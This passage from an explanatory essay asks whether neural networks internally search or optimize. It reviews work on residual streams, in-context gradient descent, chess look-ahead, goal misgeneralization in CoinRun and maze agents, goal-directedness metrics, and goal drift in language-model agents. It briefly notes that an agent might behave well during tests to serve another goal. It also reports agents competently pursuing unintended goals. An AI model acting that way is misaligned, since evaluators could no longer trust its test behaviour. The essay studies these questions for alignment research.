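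Models learn the reversal during training. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and had begun to appear by 21%. It is strongest in the first two-thirds of a model's layers, which roughly fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that much of the first half erases information.

To find out whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the earlier layer's output. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer in many cases wrote in the same direction as the missing output. The Newton network does the same:

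| First layer's output | Value after the first layer | Second layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled, +1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Normal, +0.5 | 1.5 | −0.083 |
| Removed, 0 | 1 | +0.5 |

Neighboring layers with opposite outputs are evidence against smooth refinement but not against convergence, because a converging process can overshoot and then correct itself, as Newton's rule does in its first two steps. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a layer's output puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use, and that other repair mechanisms may explain the compensation.

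A further experiment suggests that the correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes in its input along the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly. The responses clustered around two values. In some directions, adding 1 to the stream made the layer subtract about 1, which cancels the change. Newton's rule does the same to small errors near the root, where one step takes 1.42421 to 1.41425. In other directions, the layer added about 0.5 more, which makes a disturbance grow, so the layer can't pull the whole stream back towards one state.

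Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses the context to erase the wrong ones. For example, when the model reaches "202" in 1,808,202, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might erase those that don't fit. This would be closer to comparing alternatives than anything the Newton network does. But they did not test the idea, and even if it is right, it wouldn't by itself show that the model scores options against an objective.

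### Networks that repeat one block

Some networks apply one block repeatedly with the same parameters, and users can choose the number of repetitions after training. This removes both differences between a residual network and an ordinary iterative algorithm. It also makes Flint's question easier to test, because experimenters can start the block from different states, run it for many repetitions and see what state it reaches.

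In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) call a network path-independent if, given enough computation, it settles into the same behavior from any starting state. Newton's rule for √2 reaches 1.41421 from both 1 and 5, but it reaches −1.41421 from −1, so it is path-independent among positive starting values but not among all starting values.

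Anil and colleagues studied equilibrium models, a broad class of networks built around such a settled state. More path-independent networks tended to do better on problems that were harder than their training problems and needed more repetitions. Performance on these harder problems also improved when the researchers promoted path independence and worsened when they penalized it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the interventions might have affected the networks in other ways.

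A language model can show this behavior too. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a model that repeats a block before it produces each token, and reported that it was path-independent. How quickly it settled depended on the context. More repetitions greatly improved its performance on reasoning tasks. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), the model has 3.5 billion parameters, and with up to 50 repetitions it uses as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues call their work a proof of concept because they trained only one model at this scale.

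Repetition has drawbacks that help explain why ordinary models have a fixed stack of layers. *LoopCoder-v2* notes that each repetition requires another full pass through the block, and that memory use grows with the number of repetitions in standard implementations. Designers also have to prevent the kind of explosion that Jastrzębski and colleagues saw. The network in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) scales its updates and has a gate that favors leaving the state unchanged. It also receives the current step number, so its update rule can change between steps even though its parameters stay the same. Overwriting its state late in a run is therefore not equivalent to starting a new run from that state.

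Path independence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A block that halves every number in its state converges to zero from any starting point, whatever problem it receives. Anil and colleagues did find that path independence on an unfamiliar problem strongly correlates with a correct answer, but only for networks that did well on familiar problems.

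## Which definition a single forward pass can satisfy

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint classifies a feed-forward network that identifies faces, in which information passes through the layers once without loops, as an AI system but not an optimizing system. He gives the example while comparing his ideas with those of Eric Drexler, who had pointed out that the most economically important AI systems are not goal-directed agents. Flint treats optimizing systems as a class smaller than all AI services but larger than the class of agents. One of his readers found this puzzling, because almost any control system meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system, so thermostats would have to be AI systems.

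Flint's definition applies to whole physical systems, so whether the face network is an optimizer under it depends on what one counts as the system. The system could be the activations during one pass, the single step from photo to name, or the network together with something its output affects.

### The activations during one pass

Suppose the system is only the residual stream while the network processes one photo. The refinement measurements suggest that the stream often approaches its final value, but that alone doesn't show that it has a basin of attraction.

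In a toy network whose stream is a single number, h, each of six layers adds (h − h³)/2. The network outputs "Alice" if the final number is positive and "Bob" if it is negative. A photo that enters as 0.2 leaves as 0.995, and one that enters as −0.2 leaves as −0.995. If someone changes h from 0.9 to 0.3 partway through, the remaining layers push it back up towards 1, but if they change it to −0.3, the network outputs "Bob". No later layer can correct this, because the photo entered only at the start and the stream held the only record of it.

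The network that finds the square root of two doesn't have this weakness, because every layer contains the 2, whereas a face classifier has to get its target from the photo. Some networks receive their input again at every step, which would help. In a transformer, later layers may also be able to restore one token's overwritten stream from the other tokens' streams.

To show that a real network has a basin and a target set, experimenters would have to hold the input constant and choose a small region of final streams as the target. The set of all streams that produce the right name is too large. Even if the toy network's layers added nothing, changing 0.9 to 0.3 would leave the answer "Alice", because half of all numbers give that answer.

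The experimenters would then have to overwrite the stream after each layer with many different values, and show that the basin, the set of values from which the stream still reaches the target, is much larger than the target. Patrawala and colleagues found that disturbances in some directions grow, which suggests that any basin in the language models they studied would be narrow in those directions.

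### A single step from photo to name

One can also ignore the layers and treat the pass as a single step that turns a photo into a name. The pass then has no trajectory to disturb, as with the one-step algebra program. Photos and names don't share a space, so nothing can move from outside a target set to inside it. Changing a few pixels gives the network a different input and doesn't disturb it on the way to an answer. With this choice of system, Flint was right that the face network is not an optimizing system.

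The search-based definition can still apply, because it concerns how the network calculates the name, but a face classifier is an awkward case. A typical classifier scores every name and outputs the highest-scoring one, so it has options, scores and a selection. But it seems to lack an objective for evaluating each name, because the score for "Alice" only measures how strongly the photo shows features that went with Alice in training. If the network instead stored a typical picture of each person and chose the one closest to the photo, "be close to the photo" would look a lot like the predictive thermostat's "be close to 20°C". Hubinger and colleagues' view that classifiers generally don't search makes sense only if ranking the possible outputs isn't enough for search. Otherwise every language model would be an optimizer, because it scores every possible next token.

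### A network in a loop

Suppose a similar network outputs the position of a person's face in a picture, and a motor turns the camera towards it. If someone else pushes the camera aside, the next picture shows the face off center and the camera turns back. The person being filmed, the camera, the motor and the network form an optimizing system, and its basin contains every camera angle from which the face is visible. The network makes one feed-forward pass per picture and never compares the directions in which the camera could turn.

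A commenter on Flint's post described a larger case, in which one system consults a huge predictive model about how to carry out tasks. The two together could reach goals in a wide range of environments, although neither would be an optimizing system by itself.

A language model forms a loop with its own text, since every token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. A disturbance to this loop is an edit to the text. If someone changes a correct 7 in the model's working to a 9, and the model later writes a correction and reaches the right answer, the loop has recovered. Experimenters would have to make many such edits and compare the final answers to establish a basin. Because the text only gets longer, the target has to be a property such as "ends with the right answer" rather than a fixed text. The loop can converge even if no single pass performs a search.

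### How much search fits into a fixed depth

A forward pass has few successive steps, but each step can do many calculations at once. A network could keep one stream for each of the grid's 25 squares, with layers that pass information only between neighboring squares. The first layer marks the squares next to the goal, the next layer marks their neighbors, and so on. After eight layers, the marks reach the opposite corner, and the robot can move to whichever neighboring square was marked first. This is the search robot's procedure run backwards from the goal, with one layer for each round.

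In bidirectional search, marks spread from the robot and the goal at the same time and meet after only four layers. But walls can turn the grid into a single corridor that winds through all 25 squares, making the route 24 moves long. A network with eight layers can't find a route that long, even by searching from both ends.

Language models have a similar limit. A pass can use internal states from earlier tokens, but these states feed only into later layers. So a chain of calculations that never goes through the written text can't have more steps than the model has layers, however long the text is.

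### Gradient descent on examples in the prompt

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues described how a forward pass could carry out an optimization algorithm. They studied in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters.

Suppose the prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x, and the network has to predict the y that goes with x. Gradient descent could fit a rule y = Wx to the examples by reducing the squared error:

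L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from W = 0, one step of size η gives W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the query is then

Wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

An attention layer can calculate this directly by multiplying the query by each example's input and using the result to weight that example's answer. The construction leaves out the softmax, the step in ordinary attention that makes the weights positive and add up to 1.

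To prepare for the next step, the layer also subtracts from each example's answer the part that the rule already explains. The next layer does the same calculation with what is left. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and η is 0.2:

| After layer | What is left of the examples' answers | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
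| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

The correct prediction is 6, and each layer halves the error, although the network never stores W.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on random problems of this kind to see whether training produces this algorithm. A network with one attention layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, including on inputs outside the range it was trained on. Its weights also matched the construction after a correction for scale. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step. For a five-layer network, this match required fitting ten extra numbers. The match was worse when the researchers restored the softmax and other standard parts of a transformer.

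Researchers also disagree about which algorithm transformers learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, a class that includes Newton's method. In the example, the slope starts at −5 and changes at a rate of 2.5, so Newton's method would reach the correct W of 2 in one step. Either algorithm would be a form of optimization.

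The evidence for learned gradient descent is much weaker for language models. According to *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), it comes from transformers trained on random linear regression problems, which do not resemble ordinary text. Von Oswald and colleagues made their setup somewhat closer to ordinary prompts by putting inputs and answers in separate tokens. A two-layer network then seemed to learn to join each input to its answer in the first layer and take one step of gradient descent in the second. They hypothesized that language models learn from their prompts in similar ways, but acknowledged that their findings cover only small transformers and simple regression problems. Language models can also use a prompt in other ways, such as copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

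The construction has all four parts of the search-based definition if gradient descent does. The options are the possible values of W, the objective is to fit the examples, and each layer computes an improvement to W and applies it. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore call their trained networks mesa-optimizers. It is less clear whether a one-layer network meets the definition, because it evaluates one formula once, like the program that solves for a minimum with algebra.

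The objective is also narrow, since it concerns only the examples in the prompt and nothing outside the network. A commenter on Flint's post noted that programs often run an optimizer on a subproblem, such as computing the square root in the quadratic formula, and then use the result in a calculation that doesn't itself improve a guess step by step. The commenter warned that aligning these optimizers might not align the whole system.

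The construction lacks the robustness that Flint's definition requires, though ordinary gradient descent has it. If someone adds 10 to the prediction after the first layer, the next two layers still add 1.5 and 0.75, giving 15.25, because they compute their corrections from the examples alone and not from the running prediction. Overwriting what is left of the examples' answers also does lasting damage, because the later layers have no other copy of them. The pass arguably searches, but its activations don't converge on the right answer after a disturbance.

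### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for algorithms in a network not trained for such research. They pointed out that earlier findings of learned optimization, including those of von Oswald and colleagues, came from simple tasks and models built for research. They studied Leela's policy network without its tree search. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the residual stream for one square at a time.

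"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, it should use information about h4.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the stream for one square into a pass on the original board, a technique called activation patching. Doing this in layer 10 for the square of the player's second move, such as h4, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding this one, the altered square and the square of the first move, lowered them by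 an average of only 0.55. The network therefore uses the information on the second move's square, and the last layers don't restore it after the patch overwrites it.

Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that moves information from the later square to the square of the first move. Setting one of about 1.5 million attention weights to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from activations, identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

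A network could look ahead without searching if it followed only one promising line of play. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good. Disrupting the square of the player's second move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network compared where the two lines lead.

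Cruz also found weak traces of the player's fourth move, but could not determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. Some evidence points towards specialized patterns. For example, one attention head matters more when a line ends in checkmate, and another when it doesn't. Patching also showed that the opponent's replies had little direct effect when they were on squares of their own, although a chess search normally has to consider them. Jenner and colleagues suggested this may be because the replies in their puzzles are usually obvious.

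Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann and colleagues found that look-ahead works much as usual in 8,648 puzzles that an earlier layer solves but the final output gets wrong. When they altered the stream to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The network can also estimate the chance of winning from any position, and in 97.0% of the puzzles its estimate is higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

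The chess network therefore meets part of the search-based definition. There is some evidence that it considers more than one option, and good evidence that later moves affect its choice. But these studies don't identify an objective that the network uses to score each line, and the move it selects sometimes conflicts with its estimate of who will win. A preference for safety in its objective could explain this conflict, but researchers would still have to find that objective inside the network.

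### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent built without a model of the game or a search procedure. They found plans in its internal activity and confirmed that changing these plans affected its behavior.

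Bush and colleagues report that the agent's algorithm strongly resembles a parallel bidirectional search. If this is right, the options are possible plans, and the agent must represent the objective at least well enough to search backward from it. A plan that connects the start to the goal would pass the test, and the plan's effect on behavior suggests that the agent selects it. The agent matches the four parts more closely than the chess network does, though this depends partly on a qualitative interpretation of the algorithm.

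However, the Sokoban agent is a recurrent network. It applies the same layers repeatedly and carries its internal state from one move to the next, so it can continue a search for more rounds than it has layers. Bush and colleagues found that the plans appeared during training at the same time as the agent became able to benefit from extra computation.

Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), whose work Jenner and colleagues describe, provide a closer parallel for networks with a fixed depth. They found an interpretable reasoning algorithm in a small transformer trained to find paths through trees. A fixed number of layers can handle this task if the paths are short enough.

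## Testing from the outside whether a trained agent pursues an outcome

The chess and Sokoban studies required access to the networks' activations. An experimenter can test an agent against an outcome-based definition just by running it and changing its surroundings. But agents often cope with one kind of change and not another, so a useful test has to include several kinds.

### The steps of a test

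Suppose a robot of unknown design always drives from the bottom left corner of the 5×5 grid to a marked square in the top right corner. An experimenter can find out what it is pursuing as follows:

1. Name a candidate outcome and its rivals. The robot might be heading for the mark or for the corner, or it might just be making four moves right and four up.
2. Fix a baseline. Eight random moves reach the corner about once in 936 tries, so a robot that arrives every time isn't just lucky.
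3. Vary the start, the obstacles and the goal's place. If the mark is in another square and the robot still drives to the corner, it isn't heading for the mark.
4. Displace the robot during a run. This is the kind of perturbation that Flint's definition requires a system to withstand.
5. Check separately that the robot has the skills it needs. If it gets stuck at a wall, give it a task in which it only has to get around a wall. If it fails there too, getting stuck is not evidence about its goal.
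6. Compare how well each candidate predicts everything the robot did, including its mistakes.

Four designs show why one kind of change is not enough:

| How the robot works | New start | Push during the run | Moved mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays four moves right and four up | Arrives | Can miss | Goes to the old corner |
| Plans once, then drives blindly | Arrives | Can miss | Arrives |
| Looks up each move in a table of 24 entries | Arrives | Arrives | Goes to the old corner |
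| Locates the mark and plans before each move | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives |

Even the robot that replays its moves reaches the mark from every starting square, because the edges of the grid stop it from going too far. An experimenter who varied only the starting square would wrongly conclude that all four robots steer towards the mark.

### Agents that run past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of this kind on agents trained to play video games. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

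When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles in new layouts, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. Langosco and colleagues distinguished it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

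An agent can get the coin without pursuing it, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated, as a baseline, how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so they may not have ignored it completely. In a follow-up experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent's small advantage could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

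An agent that seems to have the goal "move right" might instead have the goal "go to the wall at the end". To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The training method also uses a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. This estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to it. The agent's actions therefore fit the goal of moving right, while the critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, and neither fit the goal of getting the coin.

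More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level. So neither the game nor the type of network made the original agents' behavior unavoidable.

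### Mice in mazes

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of trials, excluding those in which the red line was in its way. An experimenter who had considered only the goal "reach the line" would have recorded this choice as a failure, although the goal "reach something yellow" predicts it well.

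In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so every key was useful. When keys were twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it already had.

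In these cases the wrong goal predicts the behavior fairly well. Another maze network behaved less consistently. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with cheese at random places in the 5×5 area at the top right of each maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested it with cheese elsewhere. In about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

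Someone who always predicts "cheese" is therefore right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues raised this to 82.4% by using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese still helped predict the choice after they accounted for the walking distance. If the mouse cared only about how many steps away the cheese was, we would expect the straight-line distance to be irrelevant. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it, and that the network has several goals that depend on the context.

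In Flint's terms, the network and the maze converge on the cheese from a limited basin. The system tolerates new walls, and new positions of the cheese if they are close enough. Outside this basin, the mouse often, but not always, goes towards the corner instead. The online post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* corrects an early mistake by the researchers. They had expected to find a goal for the cheese and a goal for the corner, and had dismissed mazes in which the mouse went to neither as exceptions. They came to think that the mouse's goals were richer than any combination of these two. A test that considers only a short list of candidate goals can therefore miss much of what an agent pursues.

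### Scoring rival goals

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, MacDermott and colleagues' measure, scores each candidate goal by how much better it predicts the agent's decisions than random guessing does. For a single decision d in a situation s, an agent that pursues utility function U should choose d with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′, s))

where the sum runs over all the options d′ and U(d, s) is the expected utility of d. The number β says how reliably the agent picks the better option. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always chooses the best option. The score of the agent's actual policy π is then

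MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

where n is the number of options and E_π is the average over what the agent does. The formula uses the β that makes the goal predict the agent best. When the agent makes several decisions in a row, the scores add up, and U also has to include the value of what the agent can do later.

Suppose an invented agent comes to a fork. When the coin is on the right, it goes right 90% of the time. When the coin is on the left, it goes left 60% of the time. Using base-2 logarithms, three candidate goals get these scores:

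| Candidate goal | Coin always on the right | Coin on either side equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 0.53 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Go right | 0.53 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Both, with the coin worth 1.45 times as much | 0.53 bits | 0.28 bits |

If the coin is always on the right, no amount of data can distinguish the three goals. When the coin can be on either side, the mixed goal predicts the agent's behavior best, as one might expect, since the agent resembles the mouse in the maze.

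MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a 4×10 grid where an agent has to walk past a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. When they made the agent choose more of its moves at random, its score fell towards zero. Enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four also lowered the score for the stated goal, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its path better than the stated goal did.

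This makes the best-scoring goal hard to interpret, since it may be too narrow or only a step towards the real goal. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for a goal about the intermediate state as for one about the outcome. For example, an agent that works towards something next week must also appear to work towards something tomorrow. The score also depends on which situations occur, so two almost identical agents can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment.

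Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that problems like these prevent any objective measurement. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. One can always add another detail to the goal. They also point out that when two mice respond to each other's moves, it quickly becomes intractable to work out what each should do. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

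This is right about the score, but it doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. Two experimenters who agree on the candidates and the situations should get the same ranking. That is enough to show that "move right" predicts the CoinRun agents' behavior better than "get the coin", even if neither fully describes the agents' goal.

### Separating effort from ability

A low score doesn't show whether an agent lacks the goal or the skill to reach it. Langosco and colleagues addressed this with Orseau and colleagues' test of whether a system is better described as an agent or a device. They compared policies that fail in different ways when something on a small grid moves. The test gave a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random everywhere else. The test can therefore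 distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that has stopped functioning, but it may not clearly distinguish a clumsy agent with the right goal from one that hardly tries.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured ability separately. They defined goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

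A score of 1 means that a model does as well as its abilities allow, so even a weak model can score 1. A score of 0 means that it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, the model's full ability would give 18 cm, and it builds a tower of 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

Estimating what a model could achieve is difficult. One task used blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement was off by about 10%, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always picked the two blocks it believed were tallest, and used the result as their estimate of the model's full ability.

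They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Most models scored clearly below 1 on this task, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance.

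Another task tested robustness. The models had to build two towers of nearly equal height, but each action had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one and a 20% chance of an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appearing in the response. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high scores because they did about as well as their results on the separate parts predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had lower scores because they were nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models on the full task. The same models could therefore cope well with slips and distractions and still gather too little information.

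In another task, a tower of blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the other tasks also tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

These scores depend on how well the task was divided into subtasks. A model might score low because it doesn't see how the parts fit together, although Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right plan. The scores also measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Training may have given the models other goals, such as keeping answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model with a low score may therefore be pursuing another goal quite effectively.

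### Language-model agents that meet obstacles

Tests from 2026 apply more of the steps to language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal one square at a time. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on 7×7 grids and 78.7% on 15×15 grids. All its moves were optimal on grids without walls, but only 66.6% were optimal in mazes without loops.

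These declines could be due to limited ability, so Arghal and colleagues also reflected the grids, rotated them, or swapped the start and the goal, which leaves a grid equally difficult. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on a habit such as "go up and to the right", though the tests could have missed small effects.

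The model was less robust to distractions. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The result resembles that of the keys and chests experiment, except that this model usually ignored the key.

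A tester can also displace a language-model agent during a run by changing the record of what it has done. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize profit in a simulated stock market, while news and messages urged them to invest in companies with low emissions. They measured drift from 0 (all the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal) to 1 (all of it in the other stocks). The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, barely drifted over 30 steps.

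Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the messages, generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The models' robustness to pressure thus didn't predict whether they would recover from a bad starting point.

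In another version, the models had instructions to minimize emissions for a while and then switch to profit. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini some time after the switch, most recognized that the goal was now profit. They put new money into profitable stocks, but many never sold the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Unclear instructions may be part of the reason. In the takeover test with a single goal, GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks it already held. An experimenter therefore has to check whether an agent understands its task, as well as whether it has the skills to do it.

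The kind of disturbance matters in other long tasks too. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) takes the tasks that an agent controlling a body completes under normal conditions, and reports what share it still completes when something goes wrong. Gemini still completed a larger share when its actions had random effects than when the experimenters interrupted it. Qwen3-4B, a small fine-tuned model, also still completed many of its tasks when its actions had random effects, although its training included no explicit examples of recovery. These shares are hard to compare between models because each model completed a different set of tasks under normal conditions. Even without disturbances, the four models' success rates were 1.5 to 30.1 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest.

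*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes experiments that placed obstacles in an agent's own output. A language model had to write a program in several parts, and the experimenters wrote the beginning of the next part. The model scored about 0.63 when it could ignore or easily adapt the beginning, and about 0.15 when the beginning was designed to mislead it. For example, after the characters "0 +", Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct often wrote a complex number unrelated to the program. Even when the model failed to write the correct next step, the experimenters could often read that step from its activations, so failure to recover does not prove that an agent has lost its goal.

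### What a passed test leaves open

Experimenters can try only finitely many changes. The CoinRun agent passed through the permeable wall in all 114 trials, but an agent with a 2.6% chance of doing something else each time would still have a one in twenty chance of the same result. That calculation applies only to levels like those in the test. Random testing would hardly have revealed KataGo's weakness, which researchers found by training an adversary. Changes chosen to make an agent fail are therefore more informative than the same number of random changes.

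Several goals will still fit an agent's behaviour, however many changes it withstands. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an agent that learns that its environment has changed but not exactly how. It proves that, for any set of observed data, one can construct two models of the world that both fit the data but imply opposite extremes in how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. An observer who doesn't know which model the agent has can't predict its choice.

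Experimenters can reduce the ambiguity by designing new situations in which to test the agent. Arghal and colleagues note that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent acts optimally, generalizes perfectly and hides nothing relevant from the observer. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language models. For example, an agent might behave well during a test because this serves some other goal.

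Mistaken beliefs also make failures harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's representation of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The reconstructions were blurry, and changing activations in a single layer didn't change the model's moves, so this is only tentative evidence about what the model believed. But it fits the case of the search robot that pushes against a wall missing from its map.

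Passing these tests doesn't show what mechanism an agent uses. The robot with a sensor for the beacon and a table of 600 moves would still reach the beacon if it started somewhere new, if it was pushed or if the beacon was moved, even though it never compares two routes. Langosco and colleagues likewise state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

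## Whether pursuing a goal in new situations requires internal search

The robot with a sensor and a table of 600 moves passes the same tests as a planner only because someone filled in an entry for every situation in those tests. But if a system keeps reaching its goal across many situations that its training did not cover, must it be searching?

Hubinger and colleagues wrote in a 2019 footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

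Internal search doesn't seem to be sufficient for pursuing a goal in new situations. Suppose the 5×5 grid is colored like a chessboard, and a robot plans a route before every move. From a dark square it plans a route to the top right corner, and from a light square it plans one to the bottom left. It starts in the bottom left corner, which is dark, and moves right to a light square. It then plans a route back and returns to the corner. Every search has a definite objective, but the robot keeps moving between the same two squares.

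Whether search is necessary depends on which systems we consider. If any conceivable system counts, search is not necessary, because a large enough lookup table can cover any finite set of situations. The more useful question concerns systems of limited size that training might plausibly produce. Nearly all of those that succeed in new situations might turn out to search, even if other designs are possible in principle.

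### Garrabrant's conjecture

In August 2019, Scott Garrabrant, one of Hubinger's co-authors, asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. The question became known as the agent-structure problem, and *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Garrabrant suggested that an agent-like architecture might consist of a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

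He conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. Causal history is included to cover lookup tables like Block's conversation machine, whose programmers had to work out sensible replies.

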